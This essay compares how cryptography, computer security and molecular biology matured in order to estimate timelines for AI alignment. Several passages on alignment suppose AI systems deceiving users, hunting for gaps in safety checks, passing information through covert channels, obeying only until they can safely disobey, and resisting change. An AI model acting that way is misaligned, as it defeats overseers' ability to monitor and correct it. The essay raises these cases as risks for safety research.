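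### How the meaning of "secure" changed

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali presented a definition of secure encryption in 1982, the year of Shamir's attack, and published the full version in 1984. They defined security through a game in which the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and guesses which one was encrypted. An attacker who is right with probability *p* has an advantage of 2*p* − 1, so guessing at random gives an advantage of 0 and always being right gives 1. The scheme is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can get an advantage noticeably above 0.

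Plain RSA fails this test. It always encrypts a given message the same way, so the attacker can encrypt both messages with the public key and see which result matches the ciphertext. The knapsack system fails for the same reason, and anyone with the definition could have seen that without Lenstra's theorem. A secure public-key scheme has to include randomness.

In *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, Rogaway (2004) dated the start of cryptography as a science to 1982, though he admitted he was simplifying the history. Before then, he wrote, the only reason to trust a scheme was that smart people had failed to break it. Afterwards, people could also prove that anyone who broke a scheme could use the same attack to solve some well-studied mathematical problem. Such a proof doesn't show that the problem itself is hard.

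The 1982 game turned out to be too weak a test, because real attackers can often get a machine to decrypt messages for them, or at least to react to what it has decrypted. In 1990 Moni Naor and Moti Yung let the attacker ask for decryptions before receiving the challenge. In 1991 two groups let the attacker continue asking afterwards, about anything except the challenge. Cryptographers call this last version security against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack.

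The change matters because ElGamal, a scheme from the 1980s, passes the 1982 test under a standard assumption but fails the 1991 one. The attacker multiplies the second of the ciphertext's two parts by a known number, asks for a decryption of the altered ciphertext, and divides the answer by the same number to get the original message.

Many practitioners thought nobody would ever face such an attacker. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked a standard way of using RSA on the web. Before encrypting, the sender padded each message so that it began with certain fixed bytes, and a server that decrypted something without them returned an error. Bleichenbacher repeatedly altered an intercepted ciphertext in a controlled way, sent it to the server and noted whether he got an error. Each time he didn't, he could narrow the range in which the original message could lie. About a million tries were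 enough to recover it, even though the server revealed only whether each decrypted message had the right format.

The same year, Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup published a practical encryption scheme and proved it secure under the 1991 definition. Earlier designs had encrypted each message twice, under two keys, and attached a proof that both copies matched. General-purpose proofs of this kind were far too slow, but Cramer and Shoup found a fast one for the special case they needed. In 2004 Shoup reported that researchers widely accepted the 1991 definition as the right one and that standards bodies demanded it.

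Rogaway blamed part of the delay on how theorists wrote. Their early definitions described what happens as keys grow without limit, but practitioners wanted to know about the key they were using. The two groups went to different conferences and communicated little.

Rogaway also gave an example of a definition that came late because nobody noticed it was missing. For decades, engineers had wanted encryption that both hides a message and reveals tampering, and cryptographers had a definition for each goal. Some ways of combining the two protections fail, but people assumed that any combination would work, and nobody defined the combined goal until 2000. Soon afterwards, the US National Security Agency (NSA) released its own scheme for achieving both, and Rogaway broke it in less than a day. He thought the NSA's designers had lacked only the definition. Rogaway spent much of his career on definitions,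 so he may overestimate their importance, but three other researchers broke the scheme just as quickly.

### Years to each end point

| End point | Event that could mark it | Years from 1949 | Years from 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining | Researchers found an international association (1982) | 33 | 6 |
| Agreed definitions | Goldwasser and Micali's definition (1982) | 33 | 6 |
| Agreed definitions | Adaptive chosen-ciphertext security (1991) | 42 | 15 |
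| Agreed definitions | Shoup reports wide acceptance (2004) | 55 | 28 |
| Working methods | The Cramer–Shoup scheme (1998) | 49 | 22 |
| Standard practice | The US government adopts the AES cipher (2001) | 52 | 25 |
| Standard practice | TLS 1.3, for secure web connections (2018) | 69 | 42 |

Cryptography took anywhere from 6 to 69 years to mature, depending on the start and end points chosen. Moving the start from 1976 to 1949 adds 27 years to every estimate, and the choice of end point changes the estimate by up to 36 years.

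An association is weak evidence that a field could survive without its founders, and cryptography's founders were all still around in 1982, so six years is probably too short. For agreed definitions, 1982 is clearly too early, because the definition changed twice in the next nine years. The lasting definition only appeared in 1991, and researchers were still working out how six different notions of security related to one another in 1998. The agreement came somewhere between 15 and 28 years after Diffie and Hellman.

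The year 1998 is a fair date for working methods if a method must come with a proof, though few products ever used the Cramer–Shoup scheme. Most designers preferred faster schemes whose proofs treat a scrambling function as perfectly random. The first well-known scheme of this kind for RSA dates from 1994.

AES is a cipher for people who already share a key, so it marks standard practice for only part of cryptography. TLS 1.3 is a better marker. Its designers removed the use of RSA that Bleichenbacher had attacked 20 years earlier and allowed only encryption that also reveals tampering. Official adoption alone would be a poor test of maturity. The US government adopted DES, an earlier cipher, in 1977, but by 1998 a purpose-built machine could find a DES key in under three days.

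Counting from 1976, the most defensible figures are at least 6 years to a self-sustaining field, 15 to 28 to agreed definitions, about 22 to working methods and about 42 to standard practice. The forum commenter's "decades" is about right for finding provably secure practical schemes and a little long for writing the definition down. The claim that all the early deployed methods were broken is fair if it means the methods as people first used them, but RSA itself survived with longer keys and better padding.

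### Is alignment the same kind of problem?

The best reason to use cryptography as the comparison is that cryptographers, unlike bridge engineers, face an intelligent opponent. An attacker looks for the one case that the designers forgot to consider, and an AI system more capable than its developers might do the same to their safety checks. Passing many tests is weak evidence of safety against such an opponent. The knapsack system survived four years of public scrutiny before an attack broke it using a theorem that its designers could not have known.

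Cryptographers also found that they needed definitions before they could give guarantees, and that their intuitions about what to define were poor. Alignment researchers today are mostly where cryptographers were before 1982, trusting a method when capable people have tried and failed to break it. The history of authenticated encryption is a reason to test two safety methods together before relying on both, even if each works alone.

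But the cryptographers' goal was unusually easy to write down: "The attacker cannot tell which of two messages this is." A program can check whether the attacker guessed correctly. Nobody has a comparable test that an AI system passes exactly when it pursues what its users intend, and such a test may not exist. A cryptographer who recovers a secret message also knows that the attack worked, whereas a person deceived by an AI system may never find out. On this view, the 15 to 28 years are a minimum, as the forum commenter thought.

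The same difference can also support a shorter estimate. Most safety work has no equivalent of a security proof. Nobody proves that an airliner cannot crash, but flying became very safe through spare systems, checklists, inspections and accident investigations. If alignment works like that, researchers could have useful methods long before they agree on definitions, and the years that cryptographers spent on definitions would be a poor guide to how long those methods will take.

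How well layered precautions work depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If the misses are independent, one dangerous action in a thousand gets past all three. If all three checks miss the same actions, one in ten gets through, and an intelligent opponent will look for those actions. Much of the disagreement over the comparison with cryptography is therefore about whether future AI systems will search for gaps in the precautions. Anyone who expects them to has good reason to take cryptography seriously; otherwise, aviation is a better field to study.

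Cryptographers also layer their defenses. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested a new scheme, SIKE, on real web traffic, but they combined it with an older elliptic-curve method so that an eavesdropper would have to break both. Researchers broke SIKE in 2022, but the older method still protects any traffic recorded during the test.

### Has cryptography finished maturing?

SIKE was a candidate for post-quantum encryption, which should withstand the large quantum computers that could break RSA and elliptic curves if anyone builds them. In July 2022, when the idea behind SIKE was 11 years old, the US standards agency, NIST, kept the scheme as one of four for further study. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a theorem from 1997 to recover a SIKE key in about an hour on a single processor core.

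NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The main ones, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Parekh (2026) reported in a newsletter that governments had set deadlines as late as 2035 for switching to post-quantum cryptography.

In September 2026, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned that public-key encryption rests on shaky mathematical assumptions and that AI might overturn them. The warning looked justified less than three months later, when Anthropic published a quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind the new encryption standards. Anthropic had found the attack, published on 30 November, with unreleased AI models. It is better than earlier attacks only for keys vastly larger than anyone uses. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason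 to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) says that using it to break today's encryption would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. But Anthropic became somewhat less confident in the standards over the long run, and in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), 21 cryptographers expected someone to improve the attack.

On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting systems in use (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had independently discovered flaws in encryption methods that internet users rely on while testing unreleased models (Anthropic 2026). The flaws are in the mathematics, so they are as old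 as the encryption methods. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their techniques. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards. They now plan to switch their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than before.

Outsiders disagree about which algorithms are weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's wording that the most common elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA might work as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. Valsorda took a hint about the smaller curves from the fact that the advisory still allows RSA and a larger curve, but the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified both. If Valsorda is right, someone who recorded the 2019 test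 traffic may eventually be able to read it, because both of its layers would have failed.

None of this damaged the definitions. The designers of ML-KEM aimed for the same chosen-ciphertext security that researchers defined in 1991. In SIKE, and apparently again in 2026, a belief that some mathematical problem is hard turned out to be wrong, and cryptographers have never been able to prove such beliefs. The date for working methods is therefore provisional, unlike the date for definitions. The basic knapsack system lasted 4 years, SIKE's underlying idea 11 and Chor and Rivest's scheme 14. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which dates from 1985, would have lasted about 41 if the 2026 break is real. By these standards, an alignment method that had survived a decade of attacks would have a respectable record, but not one that justifies risking everything on it.

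Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, denied that the foundations were crumbling. She argued that confidence should come from systems that withstand scrutiny and change in response to discoveries, and that attacks are a normal part of that process. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but others with less at stake reached similar conclusions. CIRG recommended combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and building systems so that engineers can replace any scheme quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, described the ability to change algorithms as the real measure of readiness.

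By that standard cryptography is mature, even though some of its most trusted methods may just have failed. Researchers found the weaknesses, warned the government before publishing, and already had replacements that NIST had standardised two years earlier. Alignment researchers could settle for equally provisional methods only if they could also discover a failure in time and replace the method. That is harder when the failure is in an AI system that may resist being changed.

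## Computer security as the comparison

Encryption doesn't help much if an attacker can take over the machine that decrypts the messages. Computer security covers the wider problem of keeping computers, and their programs and data, under the control of the right people. Within 13 years, its researchers had written down what a secure system needs, but most of the industry went on to build systems that didn't meet those requirements.

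*Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces computer security to the shared computers of the 1960s. Earlier machines ran one program at a time, and an organisation with secrets could lock the machine in a vault. Once many people could use a computer at the same time from separate terminals, the US military wanted people without security clearances to share machines that held classified files. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the NSA told a conference that designers had to treat every program on such a machine as hostile. A Defense Department task force under Willis Ware reported in 1970 that nobody could yet build a system that would keep secrets from uncleared users.

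The Air Force still wanted one, and in 1972 a panel led by James Anderson proposed an $8 million research programme. Teams that had tried to break into existing systems had succeeded every time. The panel recommended a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt to reach data, protects itself from tampering, and is small enough for people to analyse completely. Its software part became known as a security kernel.

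David Bell and Leonard LaPadula then wrote the field's main definition of security. Under their rules, a user with Secret clearance can't read a Top Secret file, and a program that has read a Top Secret file can't write to a Secret one. Without the rule on writing, a hostile program could copy out anything its user could see.

The rules leave gaps, because two programs that can't exchange files may still share a processor. A hostile program can keep the processor busy for a moment to signal a 1 or leave it free to signal a 0, and a second program can read the signal by timing how long its own work takes. At ten bits per second, a 128-bit encryption key leaks in about 13 seconds. Designers found that they could slow these "covert channels" but couldn't remove them all.

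In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT published eight design principles that security courses still teach. For example, a program should have only the access it needs, and a system should refuse any request that nobody has explicitly permitted. The next year the Air Force's main kernel project collapsed for lack of money, but Steve Walker at ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, kept the research going. In 1980 researchers held the first IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, still one of the field's main conferences.

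### What the Orange Book required

Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, credits Walker with a change of strategy in the late 1970s. The Defense Department would publish criteria and evaluate commercial products against them, rather than pay contractors to build secure systems. A new centre inside the NSA published the criteria in August 1983, in a volume nicknamed the Orange Book for its cover.

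| Class | What the vendor had to provide | Example from 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing | Unevaluated products |
| C1 | Users can decide who reads their files | Unix |
| C2 | Also logs of users' actions, and no leftover data in new files | IBM's RACF add-on |
| B1 | Also secrecy labels that users can't override | A modified Honeywell system |
| B2 | Also a formal model of the security rules | Multics, as modified for the Air Force |
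| B3 | Also a convincing argument that the design follows the model | A version of Multics that nobody finished |
| A1 | Also a proof of this, using approved software | Honeywell's SCOMP |

Even at A1, the proof covered only the design, so the program could still contain mistakes. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built theorem-proving software, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann, another researcher, defended it because he thought a vendor would be three or four versions further on by the time anyone had proved a whole system correct, and that checking designs would catch the worst flaws sooner.

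An early draft included a higher class, A2, for proofs about the program itself, but the tools weren't ready. Trained specialists on one project of the time could verify two to six lines of code per working day, so SCOMP's 10,000-line kernel would have taken one specialist between 7 and 20 years. There were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

### Why evaluation fell behind

Digital Equipment Corporation, then a leading computer maker, conceived a secure system for its VAX machines in 1981. It had a prototype by 1984 but didn't begin full outside testing until late 1989. By then the intended hardware was slow and expensive compared with newer models, customers were moving from shared computers to desktop workstations, and the system didn't support Ethernet. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the project because he didn't expect enough sales.

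Evaluation added further delay. The NSA's centre spent five years examining Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, before giving it an A1 rating in 1991. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP, and its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which secure products reached the market late and at high prices, so buyers chose newer and cheaper ones, and the low sales raised the price of secure products even more. One of their interviewees recalled government buyers asking for strong security and then waiving the requirement.

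Vendors also had trouble at the lower levels, where they had expected little difficulty. IBM's RACF, the government's own example of a C2 product, received only a C1 in 1984, apparently because a new file could contain data from a deleted one. The people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and knew what they meant by terms such as "named objects", but other people did the evaluations. In 1988 someone on the centre's discussion forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

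Lipner counts 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of new versions. Only 15 were at B2 or above. In 1987 the government accepted a lower rating, telling agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Evaluations then increased, reaching 17 in 1994.

The criteria also suited fewer customers than their developers had expected. Banks worried more about someone altering their records than about someone reading them, and had no use for military secrecy labels. A Navy experiment showed that an email system based on Bell and LaPadula's rules was almost unusable. Schaefer notes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes were explicitly for standalone computers, at a time when computers were joining networks.

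Researchers came to question even the definition of security. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory imagined a computer that responds to any request by lowering every file and user to the lowest secrecy level. He argued that this computer satisfied the theorem behind Bell and LaPadula's model, although anyone could read anything on it. Researchers disagreed about whether he had refuted the model, but it had lost its dominance by the early 1990s.

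The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book in 1999. By then, independent researchers had shown that evaluated products held up no better under attack than unevaluated ones. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost.

Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good, though he was a vendor, and one might expect a vendor to think so. He grants that features like those C2 required are now common, but it is unclear whether vendors would have added them anyway.

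Products that met the Orange Book's criteria were no harder to break into, so wider adoption might not have achieved much. This weakens the common account that the criteria were good but buyers refused to pay for them, although the waived requirements support the part about buyers. Alignment researchers could also agree early on a test for AI systems and later find that passing it is a poor guide to safety. Slow evaluation would be a bigger problem for them than it was in computer security, because companies replace AI models far more often than DEC replaced its computers.

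### Worms, a memo and a proof

In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and infected perhaps 6,000 of its 60,000 machines. It spread by guessing passwords and by sending one program more text than that program had reserved space for, so that the excess overwrote other memory. The Anderson panel had described this kind of error 16 years earlier. Within weeks of the release, Carnegie Mellon University set up a team to coordinate responses to such emergencies.

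Microsoft changed its practices after another run of worms in 2001. In January 2002 Bill Gates told employees in a memo on "Trustworthy Computing" to put security ahead of new features. Lipner, by then at Microsoft, created a new development process, which the company made mandatory for most of its products in 2004. While designing a product, engineers had to consider how someone might attack it, and security specialists reviewed it before release.

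In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that the code of an operating-system kernel, seL4, does what its specification requires, a step the Orange Book had put off. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on general tools. That is about two or three lines per person per working day, hardly faster than in the early 1980s, though for a more demanding proof. The researchers had to assume that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

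### Years to each end point

| End point | Event that could mark it | Years from 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining | First IEEE symposium (1980) | 10 |
| Agreed definitions | The Orange Book (1983) | 13 |
| Agreed definitions | The Common Criteria (1999) | 29 |
| Working methods | Microsoft's mandatory process (2004) | 34 |
| Working methods | The seL4 proof (2009) | 39 |
| Standard practice | Not reached by 2026 | At least 56 |

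Counting from the Anderson report would take two years off each figure. The estimate of ten years to a self-sustaining field may be slightly too short, because the military still paid for most of the research in 1980. The estimate of 13 years to agreed definitions is more doubtful, since the agreement lasted less than a decade. The Common Criteria gave governments a shared way to write security requirements, but vendors and buyers can choose very different requirements, so it hardly settles what "secure" means.

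For working methods, the answer depends on the size of the program. The seL4 proof is strong evidence that people can build a small kernel to a very high standard, but nobody has proved anything comparable about a whole commercial operating system. Microsoft's process applies to large programs but only reduces the number of flaws.

Security arguably still lacks standard practice, because old, well-understood mistakes keep recurring. The Anderson panel described memory errors in 1972, and Morris exploited one in 1988. Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer, reported in 2019 that such errors still accounted for about 70% of the flaws the company fixed each year. Programming languages that prevent most of them have existed for decades, but an enormous amount of older code is still in use.

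Most organisations that run software are not large software companies, but if only those companies count, security reached standard practice sometime in the 2010s. They now routinely update their products automatically, isolate programs from one another and pay outsiders to report flaws, so someone could reasonably object that the bar used here is too high.

New technologies also keep delaying the point at which computer security matures. *Measuring security development in information technologies* (Percia David, Maréchal and colleagues, 2023) examined 340,569 research preprints on 20 computing technologies and found that attention to security surges late in a technology's life. Papers are only a rough guide to what companies do, but if products follow the same pattern, engineers have to establish standard practice again for each new technology.

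### The dispute over whether security is a science

Adi Shamir, who broke the knapsack system, predicted in 2002 that security outside cryptography would "remain a mess" for the next ten years. In 2017, Herley and van Oorschot argued in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that part of the trouble was a habit of making untestable claims. No observation can show that a system is secure, even though a break-in shows that it was not. Precautions therefore accumulate, because nobody can refute the claim that a given one is necessary.

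Passwords are their best example. In the late 1970s the elder Robert Morris and Ken Thompson recommended including capital letters, digits and special characters, because people were choosing ordinary English words. They also recommended storing passwords only in scrambled form, which made it hard to see what people chose. Organisations imposed the rules on users for about three decades before researchers measured the results and found that they didn't have the predicted effect.

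Herley and van Oorschot also objected to treating a mathematical proof as a guarantee about a real machine, because someone still has to check that the machine matches the proof's assumptions. They reported a consensus that, 47 years after the Ware report, security research was "still in early days".

In *Practicing a Science of Security* (2017), Spring, Moore and Pym replied that this criticism relied on an outdated philosophy of science, in which scientists mainly try to refute general statements. Astronomers can't set off a supernova to test a theory, but they can observe supernovae carefully. Security researchers similarly use case studies and natural experiments as well as controlled trials, so Spring and colleagues considered security a science already. They thought it more useful to ask why a scientific process was giving unsatisfactory results.

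The two sides disagree more about whether to call security a science than about the state of the field. Both think security researchers should stop envying physics and cryptography, and neither is satisfied with the results so far. Whichever side is right, the password rules matter for estimating maturation times, because researchers could have tested them with surveys or experiments long before they did, and nearly every computer user had to follow them in the meantime. The argument was still going when Swierzy and Pohl (2025), in *Make Security Scientific Again*, used the 2017 critique to ask university researchers whether their own security work was scientific.

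### The software flaws of 2026

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, both more than a decade old. Researchers had found them in audits that used AI models from OpenAI and Google (Constantin 2026, *PHP2Shell*). *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker 2026) explains that researchers noticed several bugs in 2024, but the bugs stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 another team built working attacks with help from AI.

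A lack of money was part of the problem. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) describes an earlier audit that found 17 issues with security implications, but examined only the most critical components because the budget didn't cover the rest. Few of the businesses that depend on PHP have much reason to pay for an audit that would benefit all of them.

The emergency response was much better than the prevention. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that news of the flaws leaked early and that several security companies saw attempted attacks before the fixes came out. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites. Administrators around the world installed the fixes, and Whittaker judged that they had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. Irei (2026) later asked in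 *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted, which is hard to answer because the precautions may be why so little happened.

Evidence about AI models suggests something similar. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access to help them secure their software. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. With PHP, too, people already knew about some of the bugs, and the new development was a way to exploit them.

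This incident shows that security methods work only against attackers up to a certain ability. Leaving a bug alone because nobody could exploit it may have been a sensible use of scarce time in 2024, but by 2026 it was a serious mistake. Alignment methods could likewise work on today's AI systems and fail on more capable ones. AI also helps defenders, who in this case found the attack before criminals did. A single incident can't measure a field's maturity, though, especially one that made the news because it was so serious.

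### How closely alignment resembles security

Peters's advice to treat every program as hostile fits alignment better than most of cryptography does. Cryptographers usually assume that the attacker is outside and that the people exchanging messages can trust their own machines. Security researchers had to plan for an attacker already inside the machine, using access the owner had granted. An AI system working against its users would be in that position, and it might use covert channels to pass information to another system without anyone noticing.

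Computer security and AI alignment also face similar economic pressures. Percia David and colleagues summarise earlier research on why developers neglect security. The people responsible for it often don't bear the losses when it fails, buyers can't tell a secure product from an insecure one, and a company that delays a product to improve it may lose the market. The worms of 1988 and 2001 did more to change behaviour than years of official criteria had. AI companies also compete to release products quickly, and their customers can't easily check how a model will behave in new situations.

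This comparison works less well for problems that users can see. A chatbot that ignores instructions is a bad product, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix it. But if a chatbot followed instructions only until it had a good opportunity to disobey, it would sell just as well as a trustworthy one, and its developer would have as little incentive to fix it as companies had to make operating systems secure.

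Security researchers have also had thousands of breaches to learn from, whereas some people fear that the first serious alignment failure would leave no chance to learn. When someone finds a flaw in PHP, a programmer can find and replace the faulty lines. An AI system's behaviour comes from training, so there are usually no such lines to find, and further training may change other behaviour. Nobody has found a part of a trained AI system that could serve as a security kernel, small enough to check completely and able to control the rest. These differences suggest that alignment could take longer than the 34 to 39 years that security took to develop working methods.

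Alignment methods could become standard practice much faster than security methods did, though. Security advice has to reach millions of programmers and nearly every organisation with a computer, but only a few companies train the most capable AI systems. Microsoft took about two years to get from Gates's memo to a mandatory security process. AI companies with methods that worked and leaders who insisted on them could probably move at least as quickly, although this would not cover everyone who downloads and modifies a model.

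## Molecular biology as the comparison

Molecular biologists study the large molecules inside cells, especially those that carry inherited information. Nobody designed the cell, so they had to work out from scratch what its molecules do. AI developers are in a similar position with their own models, whose behaviour comes from training. Cryptographers and security researchers, by contrast, study ciphers and operating systems that people designed.

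The field is easiest to date by its funding. In January 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation put the mathematician Warren Weaver in charge of its natural science grants. He persuaded the trustees to pay for applying the methods of physics and chemistry to biology. The Rockefeller Archive Center dates the programme from 1933 and notes that Weaver first called it "vital essences". The name "molecular biology" appeared in the Foundation's annual report for 1938, and Rees (1987), in *Warren Weaver*, thinks this was probably the first use of the term.

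For more than a decade, most of the researchers wrongly thought that genes consisted of protein, because DNA seemed to repeat the same four units over and over and so could not carry much information. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, describes how they explained away contrary evidence. When ultraviolet light of a kind that affects DNA caused mutations, two radiation biologists suggested that the DNA might only be passing the energy to the protein. The work on proteins was still useful. William Astbury's laboratory at Leeds, which used X-rays to study the protein in wool, also took the first X-ray photographs of nucleic acids, the family that includes DNA.

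### A shared virus

The physicist Max Delbrück wanted to know how genes copy themselves, so he looked for the simplest thing that reproduces. He chose bacteriophages, or phages, viruses that infect bacteria. About half an hour after one phage enters a bacterium, a hundred or so come out. In 1940 Delbrück met Salvador Luria, who was also working on phages, and Alfred Hershey joined them in 1943.

Luria and Delbrück's best-known experiment, published that year, tested how bacteria become resistant to a phage. Contact with the phage might make a small proportion of them resistant, or some might already be resistant because of earlier chance mutations. Luria realised that he could distinguish the two explanations by growing separate cultures, each from a few cells, and comparing the number of survivors. If contact causes resistance, every culture should have roughly the same number. If mutations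 happen earlier, the numbers should vary widely, because a mutation ten generations before the test leaves 1,024 resistant descendants and a mutation one generation before leaves two. Delbrück worked out the mathematics within two weeks, and the counts varied far more than sampling error could explain.

Results like this were easier to build on if everyone used the same viruses. In 1944, according to Bionity, Delbrück called on phage researchers to limit themselves to a few strains under standard conditions. The next year he started an annual summer course at the Cold Spring Harbor laboratory in New York. Gunther Stent, a member of the group, recalled in *Waiting for the Paradox* (Stent 1966) that only a few people joined in the first five years, but about fifty attended the first international phage symposium in 1952.

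The sociologist Nicholas Mullins used the group to work out how a new specialty forms. Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, proposed four stages, which Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, summarises:

1. Paradigm group: two or more established scientists come to see a problem in the same new way, perhaps without knowing each other.
2. Network: pairs and threes discuss their work regularly and begin to take on students.
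3. Cluster: students and colleagues gather around leading figures at one or a few institutions, and see themselves as a group.
4. Specialty: institutions regularly train people for the field and hire them into posts that belong to it.

Judging by Stent's memoir, the phage researchers were a paradigm group in the late 1930s, a network from 1940 and a cluster soon after the first summer course. By 1966 he could call molecular genetics an academic discipline. The process took a little under 30 years, but Mullins thought most such groups never get that far, so the phage group's pace only suggests how quickly successful groups develop.

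AI companies hire people specifically to work on alignment, and several programmes train them, so alignment is at or near the fourth stage. This is good evidence that the field is becoming self-sustaining, but it is no evidence that its methods work, because a group could pass through all four stages with a mistaken theory.

### A structure that suggested a mechanism

In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues showed that DNA could transfer an inherited trait from dead bacteria to live ones. Hershey and Martha Chase found in 1952 that a phage injects its DNA into a bacterium and leaves most of its protein outside. The next year James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA, partly from Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data, which they used without her knowledge.

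DNA has two strands, each a sequence of chemical units called bases, which come in four types (A, C, G and T). An A on one strand always faces a T on the other, and a C always faces a G. If one strand reads ATTGC, the other must read TAACG. A cell can therefore copy a gene by separating the strands and building a new partner for each. The structure also suggested how DNA could store information, since the bases along a strand can come in any order.

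In a 1957 lecture, Crick set out the next part of the theory, that the order of the bases determines the order of the amino acids in a protein, which in turn determines the protein's shape and function. Pairs of the four bases give only 16 combinations, too few for the 20 amino acids, so the code needed at least three bases per amino acid, which gives 64 combinations. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei identified the first of these three-letter words. They added an artificial message made of a single repeated base to the contents of broken-open bacteria, and got a protein containing only one kind of amino acid. *Switching from Prokaryotic Molecular Biology to Eukaryotic Molecular Biology* treats a 1966 symposium as the formal end of the work on the code, though Olby says 1970.

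In the 1960s, many molecular biologists thought their field was nearly finished. Sydney Brenner wrote in a 1963 letter, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology* (2005), that nearly all its "classical" problems had been solved or would be within a decade. Stent went further in a 1968 *Science* article, "That Was the Molecular Biology That Was", which he expanded into a book. The chemist Richard Dickerson wrote in a review that the book divided the field's history into four periods. In the Classic period, the gene was an abstraction. In the Romantic period, some physicists hoped the gene would defy the known laws of nature. The Dogmatic period began with the double helix, and the Academic period, which Stent thought had already arrived, was respectable and dull.

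Brenner was right that the central question had an answer. But in 1970 biologists found an enzyme that copies RNA, the cell's working copy of a gene, back into DNA, and many in the field at first refused to believe it. In 1977 biologists found that many genes come in separate pieces, which the cell can join in different ways. Brenner later admitted in an interview for Web of Stories that work that had looked routine produced important problems nobody had foreseen.

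### Tools for intervening

When Stent declared the field over, biologists could read the genetic code but could not change a chosen gene. Olby notes that practical applications still seemed far away in the 1960s. The tools for changing genes came partly from research on how bacteria defend themselves against phages. Bacteria make enzymes that cut DNA at particular sequences, and biologists used these with another enzyme that joins the pieces.

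Paul Berg's laboratory joined DNA from two different viruses in 1972. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues inserted foreign DNA into a small ring of bacterial DNA and put the ring into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. In 1982 regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria, the first medicine produced this way.

These tools also improved the science by letting biologists disable a gene to test whether it was necessary for some function. Earlier geneticists could usually show only that a trait was associated with a particular region of a chromosome.

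### Years to each end point

| End point | Event that could mark it | Years from 1933 | Years from 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining | The Rockefeller programme ends (1951) | 18 | 13 |
| Self-sustaining | Biologists found the European Molecular Biology Organization (1964) | 31 | 26 |
| Agreed definitions | Crick's lecture (1957) | 24 | 19 |
| Agreed definitions | The complete genetic code (1966) | 33 | 28 |
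| Working methods | Recombinant DNA in bacteria (1973) | 40 | 35 |
| Standard practice | Other biologists adopt the methods (1970s) | 37–46 | 32–41 |
| Standard practice | Recombinant insulin (1982) | 49 | 44 |

The figure of 18 years to a self-sustaining field is unusually well supported, because the field continued after both its founder and its first funder left. Delbrück began to lose interest in phages around 1950 and turned to a fungus. The Rockefeller Archive Center dates the end of the programme to 1951, though Weaver counted grants up to 1959, and says that government and industry were funding the field on a larger scale by the 1950s. The discovery of the double helix came after both had begun to move on. The launch of the *Journal of Molecular Biology* in 1959 is a weaker marker, since Olby found that a publisher had the idea and had to persuade the scientists.

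By 1966 biologists broadly agreed on what a gene was, but still disagreed about what molecular biology was. When a British government working group called for more money for the field in 1968, some biochemists were outraged, because they considered the subject theirs. One had described molecular biologists as biochemists "practising without a licence". The later discovery that genes can be split into pieces undermined the simple definition of a gene, but by then biologists were already using the new tools, which required only an approximate definition.

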